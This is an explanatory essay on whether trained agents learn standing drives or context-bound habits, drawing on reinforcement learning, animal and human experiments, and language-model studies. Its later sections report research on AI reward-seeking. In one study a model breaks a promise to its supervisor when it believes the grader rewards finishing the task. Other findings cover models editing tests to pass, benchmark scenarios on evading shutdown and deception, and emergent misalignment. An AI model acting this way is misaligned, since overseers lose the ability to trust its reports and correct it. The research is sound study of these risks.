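By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best score under every mix of levels, including the mix it encounters after training. An ideal policy can see which level it is in and has zero regret in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε under any mix. This bound doesn't depend on *p*, the share of distinguishing levels in training, so a tolerance of 0.02 rules out a policy that loses 0.8 in those levels whether they make up half of training or one level in a million.

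The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level. If chests were invisible until the agent held a key, no policy could have zero regret in both kinds of room, so the bound would be looser. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, where a developer may have thought least about it.

Regret is a better target for the adversary than a low score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that picked the levels where the agent scored worst. For most training mixes in cheese in the corner, about 80% of the levels it collected had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can score in these levels, so the agent learned nothing from them. Their regret is zero, so an adversary that selects for high regret leaves them out.

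In practice, the adversary keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. A more advanced version also makes small edits to those levels. All these methods prevented the failure in the "cheese in the corner" maze when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, given the true best score for each level, prevented it in all three mazes even at 0.001%. At 0%, it succeeded only where its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

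The true best score is usually unavailable outside a toy maze, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate based on the best score the agent had achieved in that level. In the keys and chests environment, the advanced adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did.

The reason is that an agent that hoards keys seldom scores well in a level with few chests, even by luck. Suppose the best possible score in such a level is 2.9, but the agent averages 1.0 and has never scored above 1.2. Its true regret is 1.9, but its estimated regret is only 0.2. In an ordinary level where it averages 2.0 and once scored 2.5, the estimate is 0.5. The adversary therefore selects the ordinary level and discards the one the agent most needs to train on. Ordinary training has the same problem with actions the agent never tries.

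### What the agent learned first

The effect of a given share of costly contexts can also depend on when the agent meets them. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proved, for a small two-layer network, that a misleading feature's early influence on the output grows in proportion to how strongly the feature correlates with the right answer. If the feature is common enough, the network amplifies it at every early step, and so starts relying on it before the exceptions have had much effect.

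In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of an agent's first goal after it learns a second. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned one goal, such as a red cross, and 96 learned one goal and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

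Early goals often persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to other things, although the second stage never rewarded them. The second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing one. The result shows that an old goal can persist after training stops rewarding it, which is less surprising than if it had persisted despite a penalty.

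When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also affected how the agent learned the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a value, adds up an object's feature values, and converts the total to a probability of pursuing the object. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the total reaches a target.

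In a simplified version, every feature starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 2.

1. Training on red diamonds raises red to 1 and diamond to 1.
2. A red cross now has a total of 1, all of it from red.
3. Training on red crosses has to add only 1 more, split between the two features. Red rises to 1.5 and cross to 0.5.
4. Diamond stays at 1, because nothing in the second stage changes it.

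In the reverse order, cross ends at 1 and diamond at 0.5. If the goals share no feature, as with blue diamonds and red crosses, all four features end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young also found strong order effects in their agents only when the goals shared a feature.

In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77.3% for one that considered only the last stage. An agent's earlier training therefore matters a good deal, but the order of the stages adds little on average.

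Gathering resources could be the shared feature in a longer training process. If an agent first learns tasks where resources always help, and later tasks also require them, the value it already places on resources accounts for part of the later reward. The agent then has less reason to learn what distinguishes the later tasks, including when they stop requiring resources. Costly contexts would have to undo that value, and they can in the model, where training lowers the values of an unrewarded object's features when that object is present. But this happens only to the extent that the agent sometimes goes for that object and sometimes for the goal.

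Brown and Young did not vary the share of contexts where pursuing an old goal reduced reward, so their experiments don't show how large that share must be to remove the goal. They also trained each agent only once, for at most two stages. Still, the persistence they found is a reason to include such contexts from the start of training, before gathering becomes nearly certain.

### When nobody has counted

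The experiments do not support a single safe threshold. In mazes of the same size, with similar training, the share of training that had to penalize gathering before the agent learned to stop ranged from about 1% to about 10%. Changing how the agent saw a dish was enough by itself to change that share. So if 3% of a training set penalized gathering, we could not tell from this evidence whether the agent would learn to stop, and for most training sets nobody knows the percentage.

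The problem won't show up in the reward curve either. If costly contexts make up 1% of training and gathering loses 0.5 points in each, always gathering lowers the average reward by only 0.005 points, and two runs of the same training process could easily differ by more than that.

Counting takes little work if reviewers can recognize a costly context. If they examine 300 randomly chosen contexts and find none, the share is probably below 1%, because a share of 1% would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time. To set the limit at 0.1%, they need 3,000 contexts with no costly ones among them. They should count contexts where gathering lowers the agent's reward, which may be much rarer than contexts where a person would disapprove of it. They should also note what the costly contexts have in common, since exceptions with separate cues are harder to learn than exceptions that share one.

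Developers can also measure the effect of gathering directly by running each sampled context several times with gathering allowed and several times with it blocked. Subtracting the average reward of the blocked runs from that of the allowed runs estimates the contingency of gathering in that context, and a negative result marks a costly context. But the estimate is reliable only if the agent can do the task both ways. An agent that has always gathered may do badly without extra resources because it has never practised, and a context where gathering is wasteful would then look like one where it is necessary. Training a separate agent with gathering blocked from the start would give a fairer comparison.

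## Do animals and people stop gathering when it costs them?

Psychologists ran versions of the useless-key test long before anyone trained an artificial agent to collect keys. They teach an animal or a person that an action leads to food or money, then break the link between action and reward and watch whether the behaviour stops. Some subjects stop within a few trials, and others continue until they go hungry.

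### Rats and food that has lost its value

In an outcome devaluation experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give them the same food away from the lever, followed by lithium chloride, which makes them ill. When the rats get the lever back, pressing it delivers no food, so they can't learn that pressing is pointless by tasting the food again. A rat that presses less than before must therefore have remembered which food the lever used to bring.

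Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found in the early 1980s that rats pressed a lever less once the food it had earned them was spoiled. The rats had never earned the spoiled food by pressing, so no penalty had taught them to stop. In the two-context model, an agent learns an exception only from losses it has already suffered. A rat that connects the lever with a particular food can stop pressing without such losses once it no longer wants the food.

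An animal has to find out that it no longer wants a food before it stops working to get it. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a review of how people and animals come to value things, describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed one group until they were full. While the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones, apparently because they had only ever eaten this food when hungry. Once the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. So even flexible learners needed some experience of the new situation, though far less than the agents in the maze experiments.

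Long training makes rats less flexible. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 food pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets made them ill. Rats that had earned 500 pellets before the pellets made them ill still pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not made them ill. Psychologists call this a habit. It counts as a standing drive by the test of the useless key, but the experiment shows little about how strong the drive is, because pressing the lever took only effort.

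The effect of devaluing food also depends on the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, while on an interval schedule it comes with the first press after a certain time has passed. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported in 1983 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats trained on a ratio schedule but not in those trained on an interval schedule.

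One explanation is that a rat trained on an interval schedule gets little evidence that its food depends on how much it presses. Suppose food becomes available about 60 seconds after the last delivery. A rat that presses every six seconds collects it three seconds later on average and earns about 57 rewards an hour. If it presses three times as often, it earns about 59. On a ratio schedule, pressing three times as often earns three times as much. If this explanation is right, an agent whose reward hardly changes with how much it gathers may be especially likely to form a habit of gathering.

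Experimenters can also leave the food unchanged and remove its contingency, the extent to which it depends on the action. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) taught rats two actions that earned different foods, then began providing one of the foods whether or not the rats acted. The rats cut back more on the action that had earned that food than on the other, even though the action had become useless but not harmful. An artificial agent would have no reason to cut back unless effort reduced its reward.

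The effect of long training has been hard to find in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce it, using versions of four published tasks. People who had trained for longer did not respond more to cues for rewards that had lost their value in any of the tasks. Pool and colleagues (2022) also found no overall effect of the amount of training in a preregistered experiment in four laboratories. These results favour conditional skills, but a few days of practice on a computer task is a poor match for a habit of many years. Participants who know that an outcome is worthless can also tell themselves not to respond.

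### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pigeons will peck a lit key that signals food even if pecking does nothing to bring the food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that in Brown and Jenkins's original experiment, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point during 160 trials. In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, Williams and Williams (1969) then changed the procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food.

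The pigeons kept pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of them lost a significant amount of food this way and that only one collected more than 90% of what was available.

The penalty did affect the pigeons, though. When a second key lit up alongside the first and pecking it had no effect, they pecked mostly at the harmless key. Williams and Williams then swapped the keys' roles without warning, and the birds soon switched too. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and trials with a white key, where food came equally often whatever the bird did. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, but the penalty did not eliminate their pecking.

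Part of the behaviour seems to be inborn. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) found that rewards and their absence changed how often pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and that food directly increases them.

Lesaint and colleagues modelled the pigeon as two learning systems. One plans and learns that pecking cancels the food. The other stores a value for each feature of the scene, such as the key, and draws the bird towards whatever has a high value. The model adds the two systems' outputs, with a weight that can differ from bird to bird.

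A simplified version shows why the pecking can last indefinitely. Let *V* be the key's stored value, which moves towards 1 after each trial with food and towards 0 after each trial without. Suppose the bird pecks on a fraction *V* of trials. Food then follows the light on the remaining 1 − *V*, so the value settles where

*V* = 1 − *V*

which gives *V* = 0.5. The bird pecks on half the trials and loses half its food. If it pecked less, food would follow the light more often, the key would gain value, and the bird would start pecking more again. If the stored value had only a tenth as much influence, the bird would peck on a fraction 0.1*V* of trials. The value would then settle at 0.91, and the bird would peck on 9% of trials and collect 91% of the food.

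Later experiments found much less pecking. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, gave 12 pigeons 17 to 27 sessions in which pecking cancelled the food. Pecking almost disappeared, averaging 1.3 pecks a minute. Some of these birds had first spent 168 to 237 sessions with a key that signalled food and could be pecked without losing it, and the penalty worked on them too. This counts against the idea that a long history of reward makes a tendency permanent.

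Lesaint and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to differences between birds. Their model reproduces the behavior of the persistent pigeons when the stored values have a weight of 0.9 and that of the others when the weight is 0.2, but they chose these numbers by hand to fit the results. The procedures also differed, since a peck turned the light off at once in the 1969 experiment, while Sanabria and colleagues kept it on for a fixed time. In another experiment where a peck cancelled both the light and the food, seven of 12 pigeons never took up pecking. Four of the other five then went through a version in which pecking could not turn the light off immediately, and three of them stopped pecking. Turning off the light may therefore have been a small reward, in which case some of the persistence was ordinary learning from reward.

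### Coins that animals will not let go of

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shops, zoos and television, and by 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases where the training broke down. The clearest ones involve tokens that an animal had to give up to get food.

The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it in a metal box for food. The raccoon had trouble letting go of the coin, and rubbed it against the inside of the box and pulled it out again. When the task required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. The rubbing got worse over time even though it never brought food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

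Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They worked quickly at first. After some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins some 6 feet, too slowly to get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help.

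In a third display, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About 20% of them began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor, and some did this with more than half their capsules.

The animals' apparent hoarding, by which the pigs lost a great deal, resembled their natural feeding behaviour. The raccoon handled its coins as raccoons handle crayfish, and the pigs rooted as pigs do when looking for food. Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift, meaning that trained behaviour gives way over time to inborn behaviour. Being fed for coins probably made the coins attractive, much as food made the pigeon's key attractive, while instinct determined what the animals did with them. The Brelands also reported only anecdotes from a business, which they chose from many failures and did not compare with control groups.

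### When the means becomes a reward

The pigs and pigeons were dealing with objects that predicted food. In a review, Rigoli asks whether animals come to value such objects in themselves, and calls objects valued this way acquired incentives. An animal might instead work for a cue only because it hopes for the food that used to follow it.

Parkinson and colleagues separated the two possibilities in 2005.

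1. Rats saw a visual cue followed by sugar water, until the cue reliably predicted it.
2. The rats then received sugar water together with lithium chloride, so that they no longer wanted it.
3. Finally they could press a new lever, which produced the cue and no sugar water.

The rats pressed the lever to see a cue for something they no longer wanted. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become an end in itself.

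A standard model of this kind of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, accounts for the result. After each appearance of the cue, its value changes as follows:

*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + α × (*R*(*t*) − *V*(*t*))

where *R* is the reward that came with the cue and α is the learning rate. Nothing in the formula looks up what sugar water is worth today. The rats fell ill without seeing the cue, so its value stayed where it was, like the value that a critic stores on a key.

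Responses to cues further removed from the food may depend even less on its value. In a 1980 experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After he devalued the food, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Money is several steps removed from anything a person can eat, so a similar effect could help explain why people accumulate it. But nobody has tested whether rats will work for the more distant cue after the food loses its value.

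Acquired incentives attract an animal less if it keeps meeting them without the reward. In the formula, *R* is then 0, and with α = 0.1 a value of 1 falls to 0.12 after 20 appearances. Real animals seem to forget less than this. In experiments on conditioned responses such as salivating, a response that has died out in one chamber can return when the animal sees the cue in another, and sometimes just because time has passed. Evidently the original learning survived, and the animal added an exception that applied in the first chamber. The two-context model ends up in the same state, with a strong shared tendency and an exception that works only when its cue is present. Rigoli notes that researchers have not yet checked whether acquired incentives return in the same way.

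Rigoli suggests that evolution produced animals that value mere means because planning every action back to food or safety would take too much computation. If money leads to good things in most contexts, seeking it regardless of context is a workable shortcut. On this account, a standing drive requires less computation than such planning but causes some errors.

Rigoli has also proposed that a cue gains more value if it predicts reward in many contexts, so money should matter more to someone who shops in several towns than to someone who uses a single market. This is close to the claim that training on varied tasks strengthens gathering more than any local skill. If confirmed, it would be valuable evidence, but no one has yet tested it systematically. B. F. Skinner made a related conjecture in 1953 about cues that predict several types of reward, such as food and water, but experiments have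 given it modest support at best.

### Doors, chocolates and circles

People can be told that a resource is useless, so it is more surprising when they fail to stop gathering it. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) gave 157 people 100 clicks each in a computer game with three rooms. A click inside any room paid 3 cents on average. A click on another room's door moved the player there but paid nothing, so the best strategy was to choose one room and stay. For some players, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 clicks without a visit.

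Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. Switching cost them 14% of their possible profit and cost the others 8%. They still switched more often than the others in the last ten clicks, when keeping a door open could hardly be worth anything.

Some of this switching was sensible, since the players had to discover what each room paid. So Shin and Ariely ran a second experiment in which some players practised first and others were told in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched less than players who got neither, but the threat of losing doors did not have a detectably smaller effect on them. With 105 people divided among six conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

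People's expectations of their surroundings make a large difference. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, had 63 students play a similar game in three imaginary casinos. According to rumour, slot machines in one casino paid less the longer a player stayed, those in another paid more, and those in the third paid the same throughout. In fact, all three casinos followed the same rules.

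In the stable casino, the threat of closing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9, replicating the original effect. The increase was much larger where players expected machines to run down, which is where a spare room would be most useful. Players also switched less as they gained experience. Neth and colleagues conclude that keeping options open may be a sensible adaptation to environments where resources run out. They also report that Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, found that people were more willing to abandon poor options when the options were easier to tell apart.

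This mostly looks like a conditional skill cued by expectations. But expectations didn't fully control switching. Even players who expected a machine to improve the longer they stayed switched more often when the other rooms might close.

In *Overearning*, Hsee and colleagues (2013) had participants listen to pleasant music, which they could interrupt with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. Afterwards, participants had a few minutes to eat what they had earned and could not take any leftovers. Those who earned at a high rate collected nearly 11 chocolates on average and ate fewer than half of them. People put up with about the same amount of noise whether the rate was high or low, which suggests that they worked until they were tired rather than until they had enough.

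The participants gave up something they liked for chocolates they could not use, so they failed the useless-key test. But their behaviour was easy to change. When Hsee and colleagues prompted people to think about what they would do with their earnings, those people earned less and were happier. They had the necessary information from the start but did not use it until prompted. A default policy that is rarely checked against its goal would produce the same result.

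Telling people their goal on every trial does not always work either. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues had participants press one of two keys, each of which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials only gold circles mattered, and getting one earned a point, while on others only black circles mattered, and getting one lost a point. The screen always showed which goal applied.

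People partly followed the instructions, but they also tended to avoid black circles on trials where these were harmless. The evidence that they sought gold circles when these were worthless was only suggestive. A model in which people forgot the current goal fitted their choices less well. In simulations, ignoring the goal changes altogether scored only a little worse than following them perfectly, so participants had little to gain from following them more closely.

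This experiment and the door game both suggest that the tendency that persists in people may be a reluctance to lose things more than a drive to acquire them. In a fourth version of the game, Shin and Ariely found initial evidence that people kept doors open because they disliked losing them, rather than because they wanted flexibility.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Artificial agents lack some of the causes of persistence in animals. A network with random starting parameters has no instinct to root or peck. It also has no built-in tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, because losing a point changes its reward by as much as gaining one. The clearest cases of animals hoarding to their own detriment, the pigs and the raccoon, depend heavily on instinct, so they are poor evidence about what reward alone would produce. The overtrained rats are better evidence, since rats don't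 naturally get food by pressing a lever.

The pigeon's task shows how much the learning rule can matter. Give it to an agent that learns by policy gradient and pecks with probability *q*. Pecking earns 0 and holding back earns 1, so the average push on the agent's tendency to peck is

−*q*(1 − *q*)

which is always negative. With a learning rate of 0.1, pecking falls from 50% of trials to 10% in about 130 updates, and it keeps falling. There is no balance point at 50%, because this agent attaches the lost food to the act of pecking and stores no separate value on the key. But if it starts out pecking on 99% of trials, it needs more than 1,000 updates just to get down to 50%. Long practice slows this agent's learning, as it seems to in rats, though for a different reason: the agent almost never tries holding back.

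Brains may also be worse than artificial networks at credit assignment. Alignment researchers raised this possibility in an online exchange about why most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits. One argued that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so someone who thinks about a lollipop while licking it comes to value lollipops and not reward. Another replied that this seemed to assume a very crude brain that credits thoughts about the current action but cannot tell which high-level goal led to that action. The second researcher said this might be true of people but probably not of advanced AI.

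A third participant described how crude credit could change what a person learns. Suppose taking a drug alone gives 10 units of pleasure a day and texting a friend gives 4, but the brain registers the credit for the drug on only one day in five. Over 30 days, taking the drug gets 60 units of credit and texting gets 120, so the less pleasant strategy becomes the stronger one. With accurate credit, the totals would be 300 and 120, and taking the drug would be the stronger strategy.

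The same reasoning applies to losses from gathering. In the earlier example, gathering gained 0.2 in safe contexts and lost 1 in harmful ones, so an agent without a usable cue broke even when one in six contexts was harmful. If only a fifth of the losses counted against the tendency that caused them, the average loss would shrink to 0.2, and the agent would gather everywhere as long as fewer than half of its contexts were harmful. People and animals might then keep gathering where a network would learn to stop.

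The researcher who gave the lollipop example denied assuming that brains assign credit badly, and asked for a step-by-step account of how better credit assignment would change the outcome. Others in related discussions thought that the brain assigns credit fairly well, or that it does so much besides reinforcement learning that we can learn little about AI from its behaviour. Another reply was that every update depends on what the current policy does, however good the algorithm, so reward cannot strengthen a way of thinking that never occurs in the brain or network being trained.

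That last reply seems right, and training also assigns credit in networks less precisely than the objection suggests. End-to-end training identifies how each parameter contributed to the action the agent took, but not which of many actions earned the reward. GRPO, for example, gives every token in an answer the same credit. Even with precise credit, a tendency can spread too far, as gathering did at first in the two-context model, where every gradient was exact.

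## Do language models learn standing drives or context-bound habits?

Researchers can give a language model something like the useless-key test by describing a situation and asking what it would do. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, is fairly close to such a test. Its 76 short scenarios cover six behaviours that would help an agent with almost any goal: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour.

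### Instrumental behaviour during one training run

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on 16 checkpoints (saved versions) of a 7-billion-parameter model from the open Olmo 3 family. The model first trained on text, then learned to imitate example answers, and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance to a mathematics problem.

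| Checkpoint | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25% |
| After learning from pairs | 38% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22% |
| End of RLVR | 12% |

The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the checkpoints on either side scored 34% and 38%. The overall drop is better supported. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the model stopped showing the behaviour in 13 scenarios and started showing it in three. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end.

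These figures depend heavily on the judge, GPT-4o. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, the two judges agreed on 75% of them at the first checkpoint and 88% at the last. GPT-4o had flagged the behaviour in 25% and 12% of those answers, so the judges would have agreed equally often if Gemini had flagged none. The average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at both checkpoints. Gemini apparently scored nearly every answer close to zero, so its scores don't confirm the decline. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their answers would have ended before any plan appeared.

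Most of the scenarios give the behaviour a use, so even a perfect judge could not tell a standing drive from a conditional skill here. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks about steps that people might not immediately notice. In another, the model must report on a delayed project to a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model. Alparslan and colleagues did not vary whether the behaviour would help or harm the task, and none of the six categories covers simply gathering resources. A closer test would use pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact, such as whether extra computing power would speed up the job or delay it.

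The rise and fall probably resembles the course of gathering in the two-context model only by coincidence. In that model, gathering fell because some contexts penalized it, whereas a program that checks sums has no obvious way to penalize self-preservation. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may narrow a language model's output towards the kinds of reasoning that the checker rewards. Talk of avoiding shutdown would then become rarer even if whatever produced it remained in the network.

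### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers have measured reward-seeking more carefully than gathering. Both are useful on many tasks, but there are no obvious training contexts where reward-seeking is penalized. Experiments on reward-seeking can therefore show whether a broadly useful tendency spreads, but they provide little evidence about whether penalties would contain it.

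*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

1. Choose two authorities, such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and two ways of doing something, such as single or double quotation marks in code.
2. Make two copies of a checkpoint. Train one on invented memos, news articles and manuals in which the grader prefers single quotes and the leadership prefers double quotes. Train the other on documents with the preferences reversed.
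3. Give both copies the same coding tasks, and compare how often each uses single quotes.

A copy that follows the grader will switch styles when the grader's preference changes. The documents describe what each authority wants but not what AI models do, so they contain no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognize the test and give the answer the evaluators seem to want.

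The two authorities have to disagree because an earlier version with one authority failed. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When told that European law required a certain style, the model inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. With two authorities in conflict, the method mostly identified whom a model had been trained to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

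They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during the run. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the law, so the growth was not just due to later checkpoints absorbing documents better. The increase was clear on short programming problems but mixed on more realistic agentic ones, where a model works through a task using tools.

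The largest effect was in a task about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish the task.

| Belief taught by the documents | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

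Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

This works like the experiments in which rats pressed a lever less after the food it had earned made them ill. The documents changed the model's prediction of what the grader would reward, but they gave it no practice at breaking promises and no penalty for breaking them. The late checkpoint then mostly stopped breaking promises. A fixed habit of finishing the task by any means would have persisted, so promise-breaking looks like a conditional skill that serves the goal of getting reward from the grader.

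It is harder to tell whether pleasing the grader is itself a standing drive. The experiment did not include the equivalent of a useless key, which would be a situation where the model was sure that nobody would grade its work. In one transcript, the late checkpoint considered whether the environment was testing its honesty, decided that the grader would run unit tests instead, and broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and allow that a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. Their definition also covers a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other goal.

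Learning a narrow form of cheating can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. In the first, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had affected more than that behaviour. In the second, a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

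### No effect in Olmo

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 while taking a course called ARENA, but did not find the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to checkpoints from before and after RLVR and concluded that the answer is no.

A null result from this method is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean a poor setup. In their study, models that could recall the documents when asked sometimes failed to use them in coding tasks. A replication would need a positive control, such as a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader, to show that the method can detect reward-seeking in that model family.

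But the difference could also be real. The original evidence comes from a single run of one model, and o3 is far more capable than Olmo 3. In *Physics of RL*, a general habit grows only if it is common enough at the start or training is varied enough, so a model that seldom thinks about graders at the start might finish RLVR without learning to do it more often. The small effect in Kimi also suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

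*Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Fine-tuning them on examples of some exploits made them noticeably more likely to use others, but only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized cheating to new coding problems much more readily. Similar training produced something close to a conditional skill in one family and a broader habit in the other. I take this as a reason to avoid general claims about what language models learn.

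Olmo does seem to notice when it is being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model mentions that it may be in an evaluation. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose when the model learned from examples, collapsed when it learned from pairs of answers, and rose again during RLVR. In the 32-billion-parameter model, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate. This is compatible with the failed replication, because a model can suspect a test without trying to please whoever set it. But it casts more doubt on the falling InstrumentalEval scores. Earlier work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that mentioning a test is correlated with safer-looking answers, and Olmo began to mention tests more often during the same training stage in which its instrumental behaviour appeared to decline.

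### A trait can spread from a twentieth of training

Most of this evidence comes from coding. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to behave well to see whether a rewarded trait spreads to unrelated subjects. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer retracts the claim. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning data. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing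 power.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built for different purposes. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on code and many other things that the conversations did not directly train.

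In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues took the 5% entirely from health. The model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code and deceptive reasoning. A trait can therefore spread widely even when training rewards it in only one domain. Conversely, training that left out health and science still improved performance on health evaluations.

Gathering can spread beyond the contexts that reward it when nothing penalizes it. Similarly, a weak push from 5% of training may have been enough to spread truthfulness and caution if the ordinary data rarely penalized them.

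All the new conversations rewarded the traits they were about, so training gave the model no reason to learn exceptions. The experiment was not designed to show what happens to a trait that training sometimes penalizes. Truthfulness would be a convenient trait to test because some tasks penalize it. In poker, for example, a player who always tells the truth about their cards will lose. Adding a few bluffing games to the training data would show whether the model learned to bluff only in games, became less truthful elsewhere, or stayed truthful and lost.

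### Ordinary examples confine a bad habit

Researchers have run a similar experiment on harmful traits. A capable chat model fine-tuned only on insecure code starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations.

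The researchers asked each model open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its fine-tuning examples were insecure code. GPT-4.1's rate stayed below 2.1%. They then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer inside a template that looked like code.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with code template | GPT-4.1 with code template |
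|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

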